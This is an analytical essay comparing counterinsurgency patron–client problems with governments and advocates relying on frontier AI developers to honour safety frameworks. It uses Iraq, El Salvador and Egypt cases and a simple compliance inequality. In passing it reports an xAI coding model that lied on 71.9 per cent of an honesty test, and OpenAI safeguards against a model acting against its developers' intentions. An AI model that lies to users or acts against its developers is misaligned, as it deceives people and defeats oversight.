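# Relying on AI Developers Whose Incentives Diverge from Safety Goals: The Patron–Client Problem

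## A backer, a reluctant partner and AI developers in the partner's place

In a patron–client relationship, one party supplies money, arms or approval, and the other does work that its backer cannot or would rather not do. Powerful states have long fought wars this way, paying a local ally to do much of the fighting. Problems start when the backer also wants the ally to change how it governs, because those who must carry out the change are often those it would hurt. Political scientists have studied this problem in several wars against insurgents. Governments and safety organisations now depend on commercial AI companies to restrain their own products, which is partly against those companies' interests, and the wartime research may help predict how well this will work.

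The American effort to build Iraq's army shows how a backer and its partner can want different things. According to the political scientist Stephen Biddle's *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations* (2017), the United States spent more than $25 billion on Iraq's security forces from 2003 to 2011 and assigned tens of thousands of its own personnel to train and advise them. By 2007 it also had over 100,000 other troops in the country to keep order until the Iraqis could take over. Washington wanted a technically competent army that would protect every sect, with officers promoted for skill. The prime ministers of those years, Ibrahim al-Jaafari and then Nouri al-Maliki, were more worried about holding their place in a potentially deadly struggle among Shiite factions, which the army might decide. They probably saw an American-trained officer with no political debts as a hidden threat.

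So the government promoted sectarian loyalists. It encouraged corruption among officers, which gave them a financial reason to cooperate, and it ignored the death squads in its own forces, which made the guilty officers dependent on the regime's survival. American trainers could supply weapons and teach tactics, but officers promoted for loyalty had little use for the training. As the American presence shrank, Maliki replaced the few apolitical officers the United States had managed to install. In June 2014, Islamic State fighters numbering a fraction of the army's nominal strength attacked Mosul, and the army collapsed.

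The rulers need not have been foolish, because to the prime minister the reform was itself a danger to weigh against the insurgents. Walter Ladwig, a scholar of counterinsurgency, makes the point generally in Good Authority's *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016), an interview about American support for El Salvador. Washington's standard advice is to streamline the military command, end patronage, reform the economy and bring in disaffected minorities, and a regime intent on staying in power may find that advice as threatening as the rebellion. In El Salvador, economic reform would have threatened the wealth of the landed families who ran the country.

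The same thing happens at lower levels. In *Hope and Hype* (2017), Will Selber recalls serving as an American adviser to the Iraqi police in 2006. His team put a moderate amount of money into one colonel's pet projects, but the colonel went on abusing prisoners and working with a Shiite militia. This is one officer's memory of one colonel, though Selber reports much the same from three later deployments to Afghanistan.

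### The agency problem

Counterinsurgency is the effort to defeat an armed rebellion and keep the country under its government's control. When an outside power funds and arms that government, the outside power is the patron and the government is the client. Economists would call them principal and agent, and would call what went wrong in Iraq an agency problem. An agency problem is the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when their interests differ from yours and you cannot fully see what they do.

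Biddle's everyday example is a homeowner and a carpenter. The homeowner wants tireless work at low cost, and the carpenter wants high wages for lighter work. The homeowner can refuse to pay until the job is done, but then has to judge whether it was done well, which the carpenter knows better. Inspection helps but takes time and money, which the homeowner hoped to save by hiring someone. The remaining gap between the result the homeowner wanted and the one they get is the agency loss. Biddle argues that some loss is unavoidable, that it grows as the two parties' interests diverge, and that closer monitoring and credible conditions on payment reduce it.

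The gap widens because of moral hazard, which means acting with less care because someone else will bear some of the consequences of failure. A ruler who is sure that American forces will save him from the insurgents has little reason to risk a coup by reforming his army. He can keep the army weak and loyal and leave the war to his patron.

Scholars applied these ideas to war mainly in three works. In *The Forgotten Front*, Ladwig (2017) argues that patron and client may both want to defeat the rebels and still disagree about how to fight, and that aid gives the patron influence only when it comes with strict conditions. In "Small Footprint, Small Payoff", Biddle, Macdonald and Baker treat the training and equipping of foreign armies as an agency problem and conclude that modest efforts usually bring modest results. In *Proxy Wars*, Berman and Lake (2019) use a variant of the same theory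 to ask how powerful states get local allies to do things that require some sacrifice from those allies, a strategy they call "indirect control".

### Putting developers in the client's place

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments and many private organisations want these companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, let outsiders check the work, and hold a model back when it is not safe to build or release. Any of these can be expensive, slow the developer down or reduce its market share. The developer also has the models, the computers and most of the people who understand them, so anyone who wants these reforms has to rely on the developer to carry them out. In Iraq, too, the backer depended on a reluctant partner for reform. The first row of the table describes the war for comparison, and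 in every other row the client is a frontier developer.

| Patron | Support it can give | Reform it wants | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside power in a war | Money, arms, training | Promotion on merit, an end to patronage, economic reform | The client's army collapses when the patron leaves |
| Government | Contracts, permits, light regulation | Testing, security, pauses, outside audit | A developer releases a dangerous model, or thieves take one, while its promises stand on paper |
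| Funder | Grants or investment | Safety work the company would not otherwise do | The money replaces what the company would have spent anyway |
| Evaluator | Technical findings, an independent opinion | Access to models, and action on the findings | Tests continue and release decisions stay the same |
| Advocate | Research talent, public endorsement | Outside audit, readiness to pause | The endorsement outlasts the conduct that earned it |

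ThePrint reports a Pentagon contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, which is a direct example of support. The failure in the funder's row comes from Biddle. Military aid is fungible, so if the patron pays for training, the regime can move its own training budget to its political friends and leave the army no better. A company could likewise move its own research budget elsewhere if outside grants fund its safety team.

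In the evaluator's row, some of the support flows from client to patron, which has no obvious counterpart in a war. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. METR, one of the best known, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and those companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free.

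Failure in the table means that the developer keeps the support and the reform doesn't change what it does, which need not lead to a catastrophe. In Iraq, everyone could see the failure on a particular day in June 2014. With AI, it could go unnoticed for a long time, because a company that cuts its tests short may be lucky with the model it releases.

### Patrons that can legislate and patrons that cannot

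Unlike the other patrons in the table, governments can make a reform compulsory. California did so in Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a policy that covers, among other things, how they judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the wording of this requirement.

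Governments can also punish a developer that displeases them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, claimed the right to refuse two military uses of its technology, fully autonomous lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute ended in severe penalties for the company, according to The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*. But the Pentagon was using its power against a limit the developer had set on its own product. A government has many aims, and safety has to compete with military use, economic growth and rivalry with other states. *The Forgotten Front* could assume that the patron wanted the reform, but with AI that assumption has to be checked in each case.

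A government also doesn't always use the powers it has. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how Washington might come to control AI companies, forecasts that the state will use more and more policy levers as national security seems to demand it, but will not take the companies over. President Trump has at times promised the opposite. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 he signed a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six AI companies and said the same day that the government would not limit AI development. One of the signatories, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had been publicly calling for a slowdown, so on that subject at least, a client wanted more restraint than its patron did. The accord does allow that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws"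 later. How much leverage that prospect gives the government depends on whether the companies believe it.

An advocate, such as a campaigning group or a research organisation, has no legal powers to fall back on. It can endorse a company or withdraw its endorsement, and encourage researchers to work there or elsewhere. It can also lobby a government to use legal powers. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the voluntary framework behind his executive order of 2 June, which sets out how the federal government reviews frontier AI systems. They did not yet ask for stricter terms.

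Funders and evaluators are like the advocates in this respect. They can withhold money, findings or praise, but a developer that can do without those things can ignore them. Evidence about what a state can extract from a client is therefore of little use in judging what a charity can extract from a company, and any further comparison with war needs to treat the two separately.

### Safety frameworks and voluntary commitments

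Developers have mostly responded to the demand for reform with safety frameworks and voluntary commitments. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, usually to a government, that the law doesn't require the developer to keep. The two often go together because some commitments have been to write a framework.

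Under a typical framework, the company names an ability that would make a model dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company then tests its models for that ability, typically during training, before release and afterwards. If a model comes close to the threshold, the company commits to strengthening security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to run it) and making the dangerous ability harder for users to reach. If those protections are not ready, it commits to stopping.

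Not every framework has all these parts. METR compared the twelve that existed in December 2025 and found that nine included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting release, and eight included conditions for halting development. The other four stated no point at which the company would stop building. All twelve provide for later revision by the company itself.

That last feature is awkward for the patron. In Iraq, the United States at least decided what the reform was. With a safety framework, the developer, as client, drafts the reform, runs most of the tests of its own compliance, and may amend the framework. Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but they still write those frameworks themselves.

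The promises have come in stages:

- September 2023: Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five other companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration, similar to those that Meta, Google and OpenAI had already made, as described in The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. A developer piloted the first safety framework the same month.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later.
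- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.
- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed the White House accord.
- 3 December 2026: The White House published the first deadlines under the accord, among them 31 December for hiring an outside auditor, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

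Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, call the September accord "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the title under which Trump published it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Morally binding" is Trump's own phrase. Biddle writes of military aid that a homeowner can take a carpenter to court, but no legal authority enforces the bargain between a patron state and its client. A government that relies on a voluntary commitment is in the same position, except where a statute such as California's applies.

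### Testing the comparison

Comparing a software company to the government of Iraq generates expectations that could turn out wrong. If the comparison is sound, developers should keep easy promises, such as publishing a policy or forming a committee, more reliably than promises that delay a product. Patrons who give support without conditions should get little in return. A developer with several patrons should be harder to influence than a developer with one, because it can play them off against each other. Afghans told Selber that if relations with one foreign backer soured, they took the same request to another until somebody said yes.

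Some evidence already points the other way. The day before the White House signing, according to Rugaber and colleagues, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all. A client that makes a reform that hurts its own interests, without an order from its patron, is not behaving like Maliki. Still, OpenAI halted the rollout amid public alarm over recent hacking incidents and just before a meeting with the president, so its commercial interest may have coincided with the public's, and one halt is not enough to show whether it did.

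Selber admires Ladwig's book but objects that all three of its cases (the Philippines, Vietnam and El Salvador) involve the United States backing a government against a leftist insurgency during the Cold War. He doubts how far the findings apply even to other wars. There is much more reason to doubt that they apply to companies, which answer to courts and shareholders and usually need a patron's money less than a besieged government does.

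Other writers have made related comparisons, mostly by using the economists' theory without discussing the wars. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the agency problem to AI systems themselves: the system is the agent, it may know things its user does not, and the usual remedies of pay and punishment may not work on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies the theory to public bodies that delegate decisions to AI. It comes closer to the case of AI developers, since outside vendors and standardised tools limit a public body's control over what it has bought. ThePrint draws its comparison from the East India Company's influence over the British Parliament in the 1770s.

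The closest work is a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, though it does not use the language of patrons and clients. CNAS (2025) describes a government that is trying to catch up with a handful of companies that hold most of the technical expertise, and that learns about their models partly through voluntary information-sharing. CNAS expects this to prove insufficient over time, because the companies will have more to lose from openness as the technology advances.

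## Why a partner resists reforms it has agreed to

Agreeing to a reform is usually easy for a client. The hard part comes later, when the client has to dismiss a general or hold back a product, and by then it may already have the support it wanted. Rachel Metz of the US Naval War College writes in *The Cult of the Persuasive* (2023) that partner governments often tell American military advisers what they want to hear and then reform only on paper, which frustrates most advisers but doesn't fool them.

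Ladwig argues that a patron's reforms may threaten a regime as much as the insurgents do, so resisting them can be rational. El Salvador is a clear example. In the 1930s, Ladwig told Good Authority, the army put down a communist rebellion by killing tens of thousands of people, then ruled almost without interruption until the late 1970s. The landed families relied on it for protection. The security forces followed family lines, according to Biddle, and officers who had taken part in violence against political activists had good reason to stay loyal. When Washington pressed for a professional army, it was asking these families to give up that protection. They were fighting the guerrillas chiefly to keep their wealth and influence, so they had little to gain from a victory that took away both.

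Fair (2019), reviewing Ladwig's *The forgotten front*, argues that he seems to assume American policies would have worked if the client had gone along, and that he never considers in detail what would have happened next. The client may have been right that the reforms would bring down the regime, in which case the patron may have been better off with a client that resisted.

AI developers similarly argue that a careful company that slows down alone hands the lead to a careless one and makes nobody safer. That may be true, but a company that only wanted the revenue would say the same thing, and a government has trouble telling the two kinds of company apart.

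### Diverging interests and missing information

American military aid tends to go to governments whose interests differ from Washington's, since countries with closer interests, such as Switzerland and Canada, don't need it. Between 1980 and 2009 the fifteen largest recipients included Pakistan, which sheltered Taliban militants who killed thousands of American soldiers in Afghanistan. Biddle reports that, in general, the more closely a country's votes at the United Nations match those of the United States, the less likely it is to receive American military aid.

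Hidden action makes the divergence harder to manage, because the client knows what it is doing and the patron does not. *Advising War* (Chinchilla, 2021) calls this "moral hazard" and notes that the patron therefore cannot easily match rewards and punishments to conduct. In 2007, for example, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the Pentagon could not ensure that American-funded equipment had reached Iraq's security forces (Biddle, Macdonald and Baker, *Small footprint, small payoff*). Judging the client by results helps little, because an army can lose through bad luck as well as neglect, and a careless AI developer can avoid harm through luck.

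Hidden quality concerns what sort of partner the client is. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection, in which the buyer can't tell good sellers from bad ones and the terms on offer appeal most to the bad ones. Biddle, Macdonald and Baker use the term more broadly, to include cases where the patron knows exactly how flawed its client is but has nobody better to support, because stable and legitimate governments rarely face insurgencies. In South Vietnam, the United States backed a coup against its client, President Ngo Dinh Diem, but did not get a legitimate successor.

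Both versions apply to AI. Until a safety promise becomes expensive to keep, a company that intends to keep it can publish much the same document as one that doesn't. A government that distrusts one frontier developer has only a handful of others to turn to, all under similar commercial pressure.

### The decision rule

A simple inequality, much cruder than the formal models economists use for agency problems, puts these pieces together. The client carries out a reform only if

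q × r × L > c

Here c is how much the reform harms the client, measured in whatever the client cares about, such as money or the risk of a coup. L is how much the client would lose if the patron punished it, for example by withdrawing aid, ending a contract or imposing a fine. The chance that the patron notices a breach is q, and the chance that it then acts is r. The client's expected loss from breaking its word is therefore qrL. When qrL is less than c, the client is better off breaking its word.

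Suppose, for illustration, that a president values American aid at 100, and that replacing his loyal generals with competent ones would raise the danger of a coup, which he counts as a loss of 30. He puts the chance of detection if he doesn't reform at 0.5 and the chance that Washington would then cut the aid at 0.4. His expected loss from keeping his generals is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20, which is less than 30, so he keeps them. If Washington attaches advisers to every brigade, the chance of detection might rise to 0.9. The expected loss is then 36, and he reforms. But if he thinks the chance of a cut after detection is only 0.2, even certain detection leaves the expected loss at 20, and the extra advisers don't change his decision.

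The client acts on its own estimates of these probabilities. *The Pros and Cons of Security Assistance* discusses work by Andrew Boutton, who finds that leaders facing power struggles at home use American aid to protect themselves against coups, because they believe the United States will not abandon them. Their estimate of r is close to zero, whatever Washington intends. It may well fall further as the support grows, since a client that hears its patron call it vital has less reason to believe a threat.

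Scholars disagree about whether q or r is usually the weak point. Biddle stresses q, because a handful of American monitors can't follow money and equipment through a government that is good at hiding them. Metz thinks monitoring has rarely, if ever, been the limiting factor. Advisers saw the corruption and political promotions and reported them, and senior partner officials often defended these practices openly. In her account, the US Army could have adjusted aid in modest steps, but it preferred persuasion because conditions threatened its own bureaucratic interests. Each may be right about different reforms, since an adviser can see who commands a division but not where a crate of rifles went.

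Sometimes L is too small. In an interview with Kaitlin Lavinder of The Cipher Brief, Biddle said that no rational autocrat would fire his brother-in-law from command of an army corps to get six American commandos into the country. In that case L is smaller than c, so the threat fails even if q and r are both 1. At the other extreme, a client may think that the reform would destroy it, so that hardly any L is large enough.

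The inequality assumes that a client that reforms keeps its support, which Biddle doubts. After an ally has taken the risks of reform, the Americans may accept the benefit and withdraw their support. If p is the chance of losing support despite complying, the condition becomes (q × r − p) × L > c. With q at 0.9, r at 0.4 and p at 0.1, the extra loss the president expects from refusing to reform falls from 36 to 26, so he again keeps his loyal generals. A developer might reason the same way about a government whose policy could change at the next election.

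The rule also treats the client as a single actor with one set of interests, which is never quite accurate. El Salvador's landed families had rivals in a rising urban business class that was more open to American reforms, so a loss for one group could be a gain for the other. A company with a safety team and a sales team has a milder version of this split.

### What compliance costs a developer

For an AI developer, c has two parts. The direct cost covers the staff and computing power needed for the tests, and the delay to the product. The competitive cost is the customers and investors lost to rivals that do not comply. The developer bears the direct cost regardless of what rivals do, but the competitive cost depends almost entirely on them.

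In another example with invented numbers, a rule holds a new model back for two months of testing. The direct cost is $100 million, and rivals that release on time take a further $400 million of the company's business, so c, the cost of complying, is $500 million. The government could withdraw a contract worth $1 billion, and it has a 0.8 probability of noticing a breach and a 0.4 probability of acting on one it notices. The expected loss from a breach is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 × $1 billion = $320 million, which is less than c, so the company breaks the rule. If every rival also had to wait two months, the company would keep the $400 million and c would drop to $100 million. The same expected loss would then be more than enough to make the company comply.

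When every rival waits, however, a company that quietly releases its model early can take customers from all of them. If that would be worth $250 million, the total cost of complying, including the direct $100 million, is $350 million, which again exceeds the expected loss of $320 million. So a rule for everybody lowers the cost of compliance but still needs enforcement. In this example a small improvement would be enough, since raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 brings the expected loss to $400 million.

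The real L can be far smaller. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares this with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation in early 2026 and Anthropic's reported revenue, which was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate Anthropic took in $1 million in under half an hour. The fine is the only part of L that the law fixes, and a company may fear the publicity of a violation much more.

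Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks breaches of AI companies' safety policies, also quotes two insiders on the competitive cost. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said that it created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure, but his remark suggests a weakness in the simple rule, which treats q and c as independent. A developer that runs its own tests need not openly break a safety requirement if it can persuade itself that the requirement doesn't apply yet. A higher c strengthens that temptation and leaves less for an outsider to notice.

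### Hermle and Leicht's prediction

Anthropic calls its safety framework a responsible scaling policy, and the name has spread to other companies' frameworks. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano argued that sufficiently good policies of this kind could reduce risk dramatically, though he did not think voluntary adoption could replace regulation. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

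Hermle and Leicht begin from the claim that only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. Leading models cost enormous sums to train, and they argue that the technology companies and large investors who supply the money will not pay for a model that the developer might then withhold out of altruism. Whatever developers are like at the start, the funding therefore favours those that behave commercially. In its strong form the claim is wrong, since investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI while its structure capped their profits, and into Anthropic, whose legal form lets its directors weigh other aims against profit. However, OpenAI has since dropped the cap, as Hermle and Leicht would have expected. Their argument still holds if backers lose patience at some point and developers know it.

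Hermle and Leicht also doubt that a company's internal structure can protect its promises, because executives and big investors can change the structure, and if they can't, the computing power and the researchers can move to another company. Their main example is the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Altman in 2023. The board gave way after Microsoft came close to taking on much of the company's staff. The example shows that this can happen at the leading company, but it is weaker evidence about slower changes of legal form, where courts and regulators may have a say.

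The next premise is that nobody outside the company can force it to follow its policy, or to keep the policy at all. That was true in July 2024, and Senate Bill 53 has since changed it only slightly, because the fine is small.

Finally, Hermle and Leicht doubt that public pressure can fill the gap. They pointed to Meta, which had no such policy at the time and did not seem to suffer for it. This is a weak test, because Meta had no published policy to break. A company that abandons one looks hypocritical to its staff and customers, and may face claims that it misled investors. xAI is a better test. In August 2025, according to Gallagher, it published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed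 for coding. The result was public, so q was about 1, and Gallagher mentions no penalty.

The prediction has held up fairly well so far, most of all in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. But "discarded" is too strong a word for some other cases. In the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Under its framework, that classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might fall short of the required standard. The company argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that it was not. That OpenAI argued about the wording at all suggests that companies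 still face some consequences for openly abandoning a policy. Gallagher's examples also come from a group that looks for breaches, so they can't show how often companies keep a promise to their own disadvantage.

A deeper problem is that the prediction is hard to refute. Hermle and Leicht say that safety-minded corporate structures survive only because they have not yet interfered with profit. By that reasoning, any promise a company keeps can be explained as one that is not yet inconvenient. A fair test would estimate c before the company decides, then check whether companies ever keep promises for which c is plainly larger than q × r × L.

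### Where safety and profit align

The opposing view is that c is often small, or even negative. Customers want models that follow instructions and behave predictably, so much safety work also improves the product, as Hermle and Leicht concede. Businesses that build on a model have particular reason to avoid one that might leak their data. A serious accident could bring lawsuits and tighter regulation and drive away staff. Developers compete for researchers, many of whom care about safety, and some founders and senior employees were worried about AI long before there was money in it.

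All of these benefits should be subtracted from c. Where they outweigh the costs, the company will make the reform without a patron, so the patron's support adds nothing. The patron needs leverage only for the reforms that remain costly. Hermle and Leicht distinguish technical research, where the interests of companies and safety advocates mostly coincide, from outside constraints, where they do not. Interests also diverge over very large accidents. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so any harm beyond that falls on other people and barely affects its decisions.

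Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the optimists. Gallagher judged Anthropic's safety reputation the strongest in the industry, yet the company's revenue was growing towards $20 billion a year. The reputation evidently did not prevent those sales, though it may not have caused them. Acts that require a sacrifice are better evidence, such as Anthropic's refusal of two military uses of its models. OpenAI's halted rollout is a less clear example.

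Anthropic's endorsement of Senate Bill 53 fits both views. A company whose leaders care about safety would want such a law, and so would a company that already pays the direct cost of testing and wants its rivals to pay it too. Dario Amodei's public calls for a slowdown also fit both views, since a general slowdown would hurt Anthropic far less than slowing down alone.

Interests can also align suddenly. Before 1950 South Korea received American aid and training, but its army made little use of either. Then the North invaded, and President Syngman Rhee had more to fear from conquest than from his own officers. He still resisted the American emphasis on training until mid-1951, when further defeats gave him a new reason to cooperate. The Americans also had to take control of budgets and promotions to keep old habits from returning. By January 1953, Biddle reports, South Korean units held 59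 per cent of the front line. The hacking incidents of 2026 may have had a similar effect on AI developers, by making an accident look like a more immediate danger than a rival's next release. If so, c could rise again once the alarm fades.

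## Leverage, and why more support can mean less influence

A client can resist its patron's pressure even when it depends on that patron for everything. Ngo Dinh Diem's government in South Vietnam needed American money to pay its army, yet it resisted American pressure for reform for years, until Washington backed the coup that overthrew him in 1963. In the decision rule q × r × L > c, Diem's L, the support he stood to lose, was enormous. His c, the harm he expected from reform, was also large, but it only partly explains his resistance. A client also estimates r, the chance that its patron will act on a threat, and growing support can lower r.

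### Reverse leverage

Reverse leverage is the client's power over the patron, which comes from the patron's fear that the client will fail or leave. It builds gradually. A patron's leaders have to justify spending on a distant government to their voters, so they call that government vital. Then they send money, weapons and advisers. The client's defeat would now be their defeat too, and their rivals at home would ask who was to blame. They can still threaten to withdraw, but the client doesn't believe them because it has heard the speeches and seen the money arrive. Weakness can even help the client, since cutting its aid might cause the collapse the patron is paying to prevent.

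The political scientist Robert Keohane described the pattern in his 1971 article "The Big Influence of Small Allies". American leaders saw the Cold War as one worldwide contest in which losing any ally might weaken the rest, and small allies took advantage of that belief. These allies also dealt separately with the parts of the American government that wanted something from them. For example, a military service that wanted to keep its base in a country had reason to argue that country's case in Washington.

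Ladwig's remedy is strict conditions on aid. Iskander Rehman (2018), reviewing *The Forgotten Front*, notes that this requires credible threats and careful management of the patron's own commitments, and that both must survive elections and rivalries between agencies. A patron that has promised never to leave can make few credible threats.

### When doubling the aid halves the penalty

In the earlier example, the president reformed once Washington had advisers in every brigade, because he would lose an expected 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 = 36 by refusing and only 30 by reforming.

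Now suppose Washington is pleased and doubles the aid to 200. Its leaders give speeches about the partnership, and the president decides that they would now find it too hard to abandon him. His estimate of r falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The expected loss is now 0.9 × 0.1 × 200 = 18, half what it was, so he brings back the loyal generals.

Doubling the support increases influence only if r stays above half its former value. If r had dropped only to 0.3, the expected loss would have risen to 54, and the extra aid would have increased influence.

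We don't have measurements of r for real cases, so the evidence is indirect. Dalton's *Smart Conditions* (2016), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a statistical study in which countries that received American military aid without conditions were less likely than others to align their policies with those of the United States. Reverse leverage predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if the United States sent aid to governments that already disagreed with it, and Biddle's finding about United Nations votes suggests that it often does.

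A patron can also raise r by making a smaller threat. In 2007 and 2008, according to Dalton, the American ambassador and the commanding general in Iraq told Prime Minister Maliki that brigades with certain sectarian commanders might lose American deliveries of food, fuel or ammunition. Maliki removed some of the commanders. The threat was believable because Washington could stop supplying one brigade without losing the war. Removing a single commander was also a much smaller sacrifice for Maliki than giving up the whole system of political promotion. The influence did not outlast the American presence.

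### Dalton's two vulnerabilities

Dalton explains leverage with two variables and illustrates each combination of them with one case. Donor vulnerability is the strength of the patron's other interests in the client's country, such as a military base or a campaign against terrorists. Recipient vulnerability is how much the client needs the aid, including whether another country would replace it.

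| Case | Donor's vulnerability | Recipient's vulnerability | What the donor did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Egypt, 2011–2013 | High | Low | Held back tank kits, fighter jets, missiles and attack helicopters after the army overthrew the elected president | Repression got worse |
| United States and El Salvador, 1980–1992 | High | High | Mostly kept paying despite atrocities, until Congress froze military aid after soldiers murdered six Jesuit priests in 1989 | The government made peace, after at least 70,000 deaths |
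| United States and Rwanda, 2012 | Low | Low | Cut $200,000 of military aid over Rwanda's backing of rebels in Congo | The cut alone changed nothing |
| United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, 2007 | Low | High | Froze its budget support when the ruling party signalled that it would ignore an election defeat | The party gave up power |

Egypt received $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, but this gave Washington less leverage than the sum suggests. Washington wanted Egypt to keep its peace with Israel and fight militants, and the administration feared being blamed for "losing" the country. Egypt's generals thought they were owed the money, and they publicised their meetings with Russian defence officials. Dalton doubts that they could really have switched suppliers after decades of buying American equipment, but the hint was enough. Congress then exempted only Egypt from an American law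 that stops aid after a coup, which showed the generals how low r was.

Foreign donors paid for about 80 per cent of the Sierra Leonean government's budget, and Britain had few strategic interests to protect there, so its threat was both painful and believable. The American aid cut to Rwanda equaled only a quarter of one per cent of the roughly $80 million Rwanda spent on its military in 2012. According to Dalton, public criticism, which stung President Paul Kagame personally, and delays to international loans had more effect than the aid cut.

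Dalton writes that leverage is roughly the sum of the donor's and recipient's vulnerabilities, but her own cases don't fit this. Egypt and Sierra Leone each combine one high vulnerability with one low one, yet they had opposite outcomes. The cases make more sense if leverage rises with the recipient's vulnerability and falls with the donor's. In the decision rule, the recipient's vulnerability sets L, and the donor's lowers r.

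One example of each combination is thin evidence, particularly when the author chose the examples. El Salvador is the most informative, because the donor's vulnerability changed while the two parties stayed the same. As the Cold War ended, Washington had less to fear from a left-wing victory, and Congress finally stopped the aid. The murder of the priests happened at the same time, though, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the change.

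### What each side holds in AI

With AI, the patrons are a government and a loose group of advocates, funders and evaluators. The table lists what each could take away from a frontier developer or use against it, and whether anyone has done so.

| Patron | Lever | Withdrawn, used or threatened? |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Contracts | Yes. The Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic in 2026 |
| Government | Chip export licences | Partly. In 2025 Washington blocked and then eased some of Nvidia's sales to China, to slow China rather than to change a developer's safety practices |
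| Government | Permits and approvals | Yes. In 2025 Delaware's attorney general attached safety conditions to her approval of OpenAI's new corporate structure |
| Government | Courts | Threatened. California can sue developers that violate Senate Bill 53 |
| Government | New laws | Threatened, mildly, in the White House accord of September 2026 |
| Advocates | Reputation | Yes. The Midas Project publicises broken promises |
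| Advocates | Staff | Yes. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 with public criticism of its priorities, and joined Anthropic |
| Advocates | Money | Little to withdraw, since grants are tiny beside developers' revenue |
| Advocates | Evidence | Yes. Outside analysts publish unfavourable findings, but evaluators often need the developer's permission to test its models |

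The Delaware case is unusual because the government could ask for safety measures when the company needed something only the state could give. OpenAI wanted to restructure, and Delaware could have objected. Delaware's conditions left a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent with the power to halt a model's release. Such an opportunity may not come again soon, because companies rarely restructure.

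Developers have leverage of their own. They control access to their models, which evaluators and, increasingly, armed forces need for their work. They matter to the economy, and they can spend heavily on politics. They also argue that any restraint at home gives China the lead, an argument that resembles the one small allies used in the Cold War. A government that accepts this argument has declared its developers vital, and will find it harder to threaten them.

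The levers also differ in how easily a patron can use them. A researcher who resigns gives up a job but loses little else if the company then does badly. A government that cancels a contract may lose a tool its staff rely on, which is donor vulnerability in Dalton's sense. The Pentagon faced that problem in 2026, when it tried to force a developer to drop some safety restrictions.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

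American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. By the following summer Anthropic had a top-secret security clearance and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into the model.

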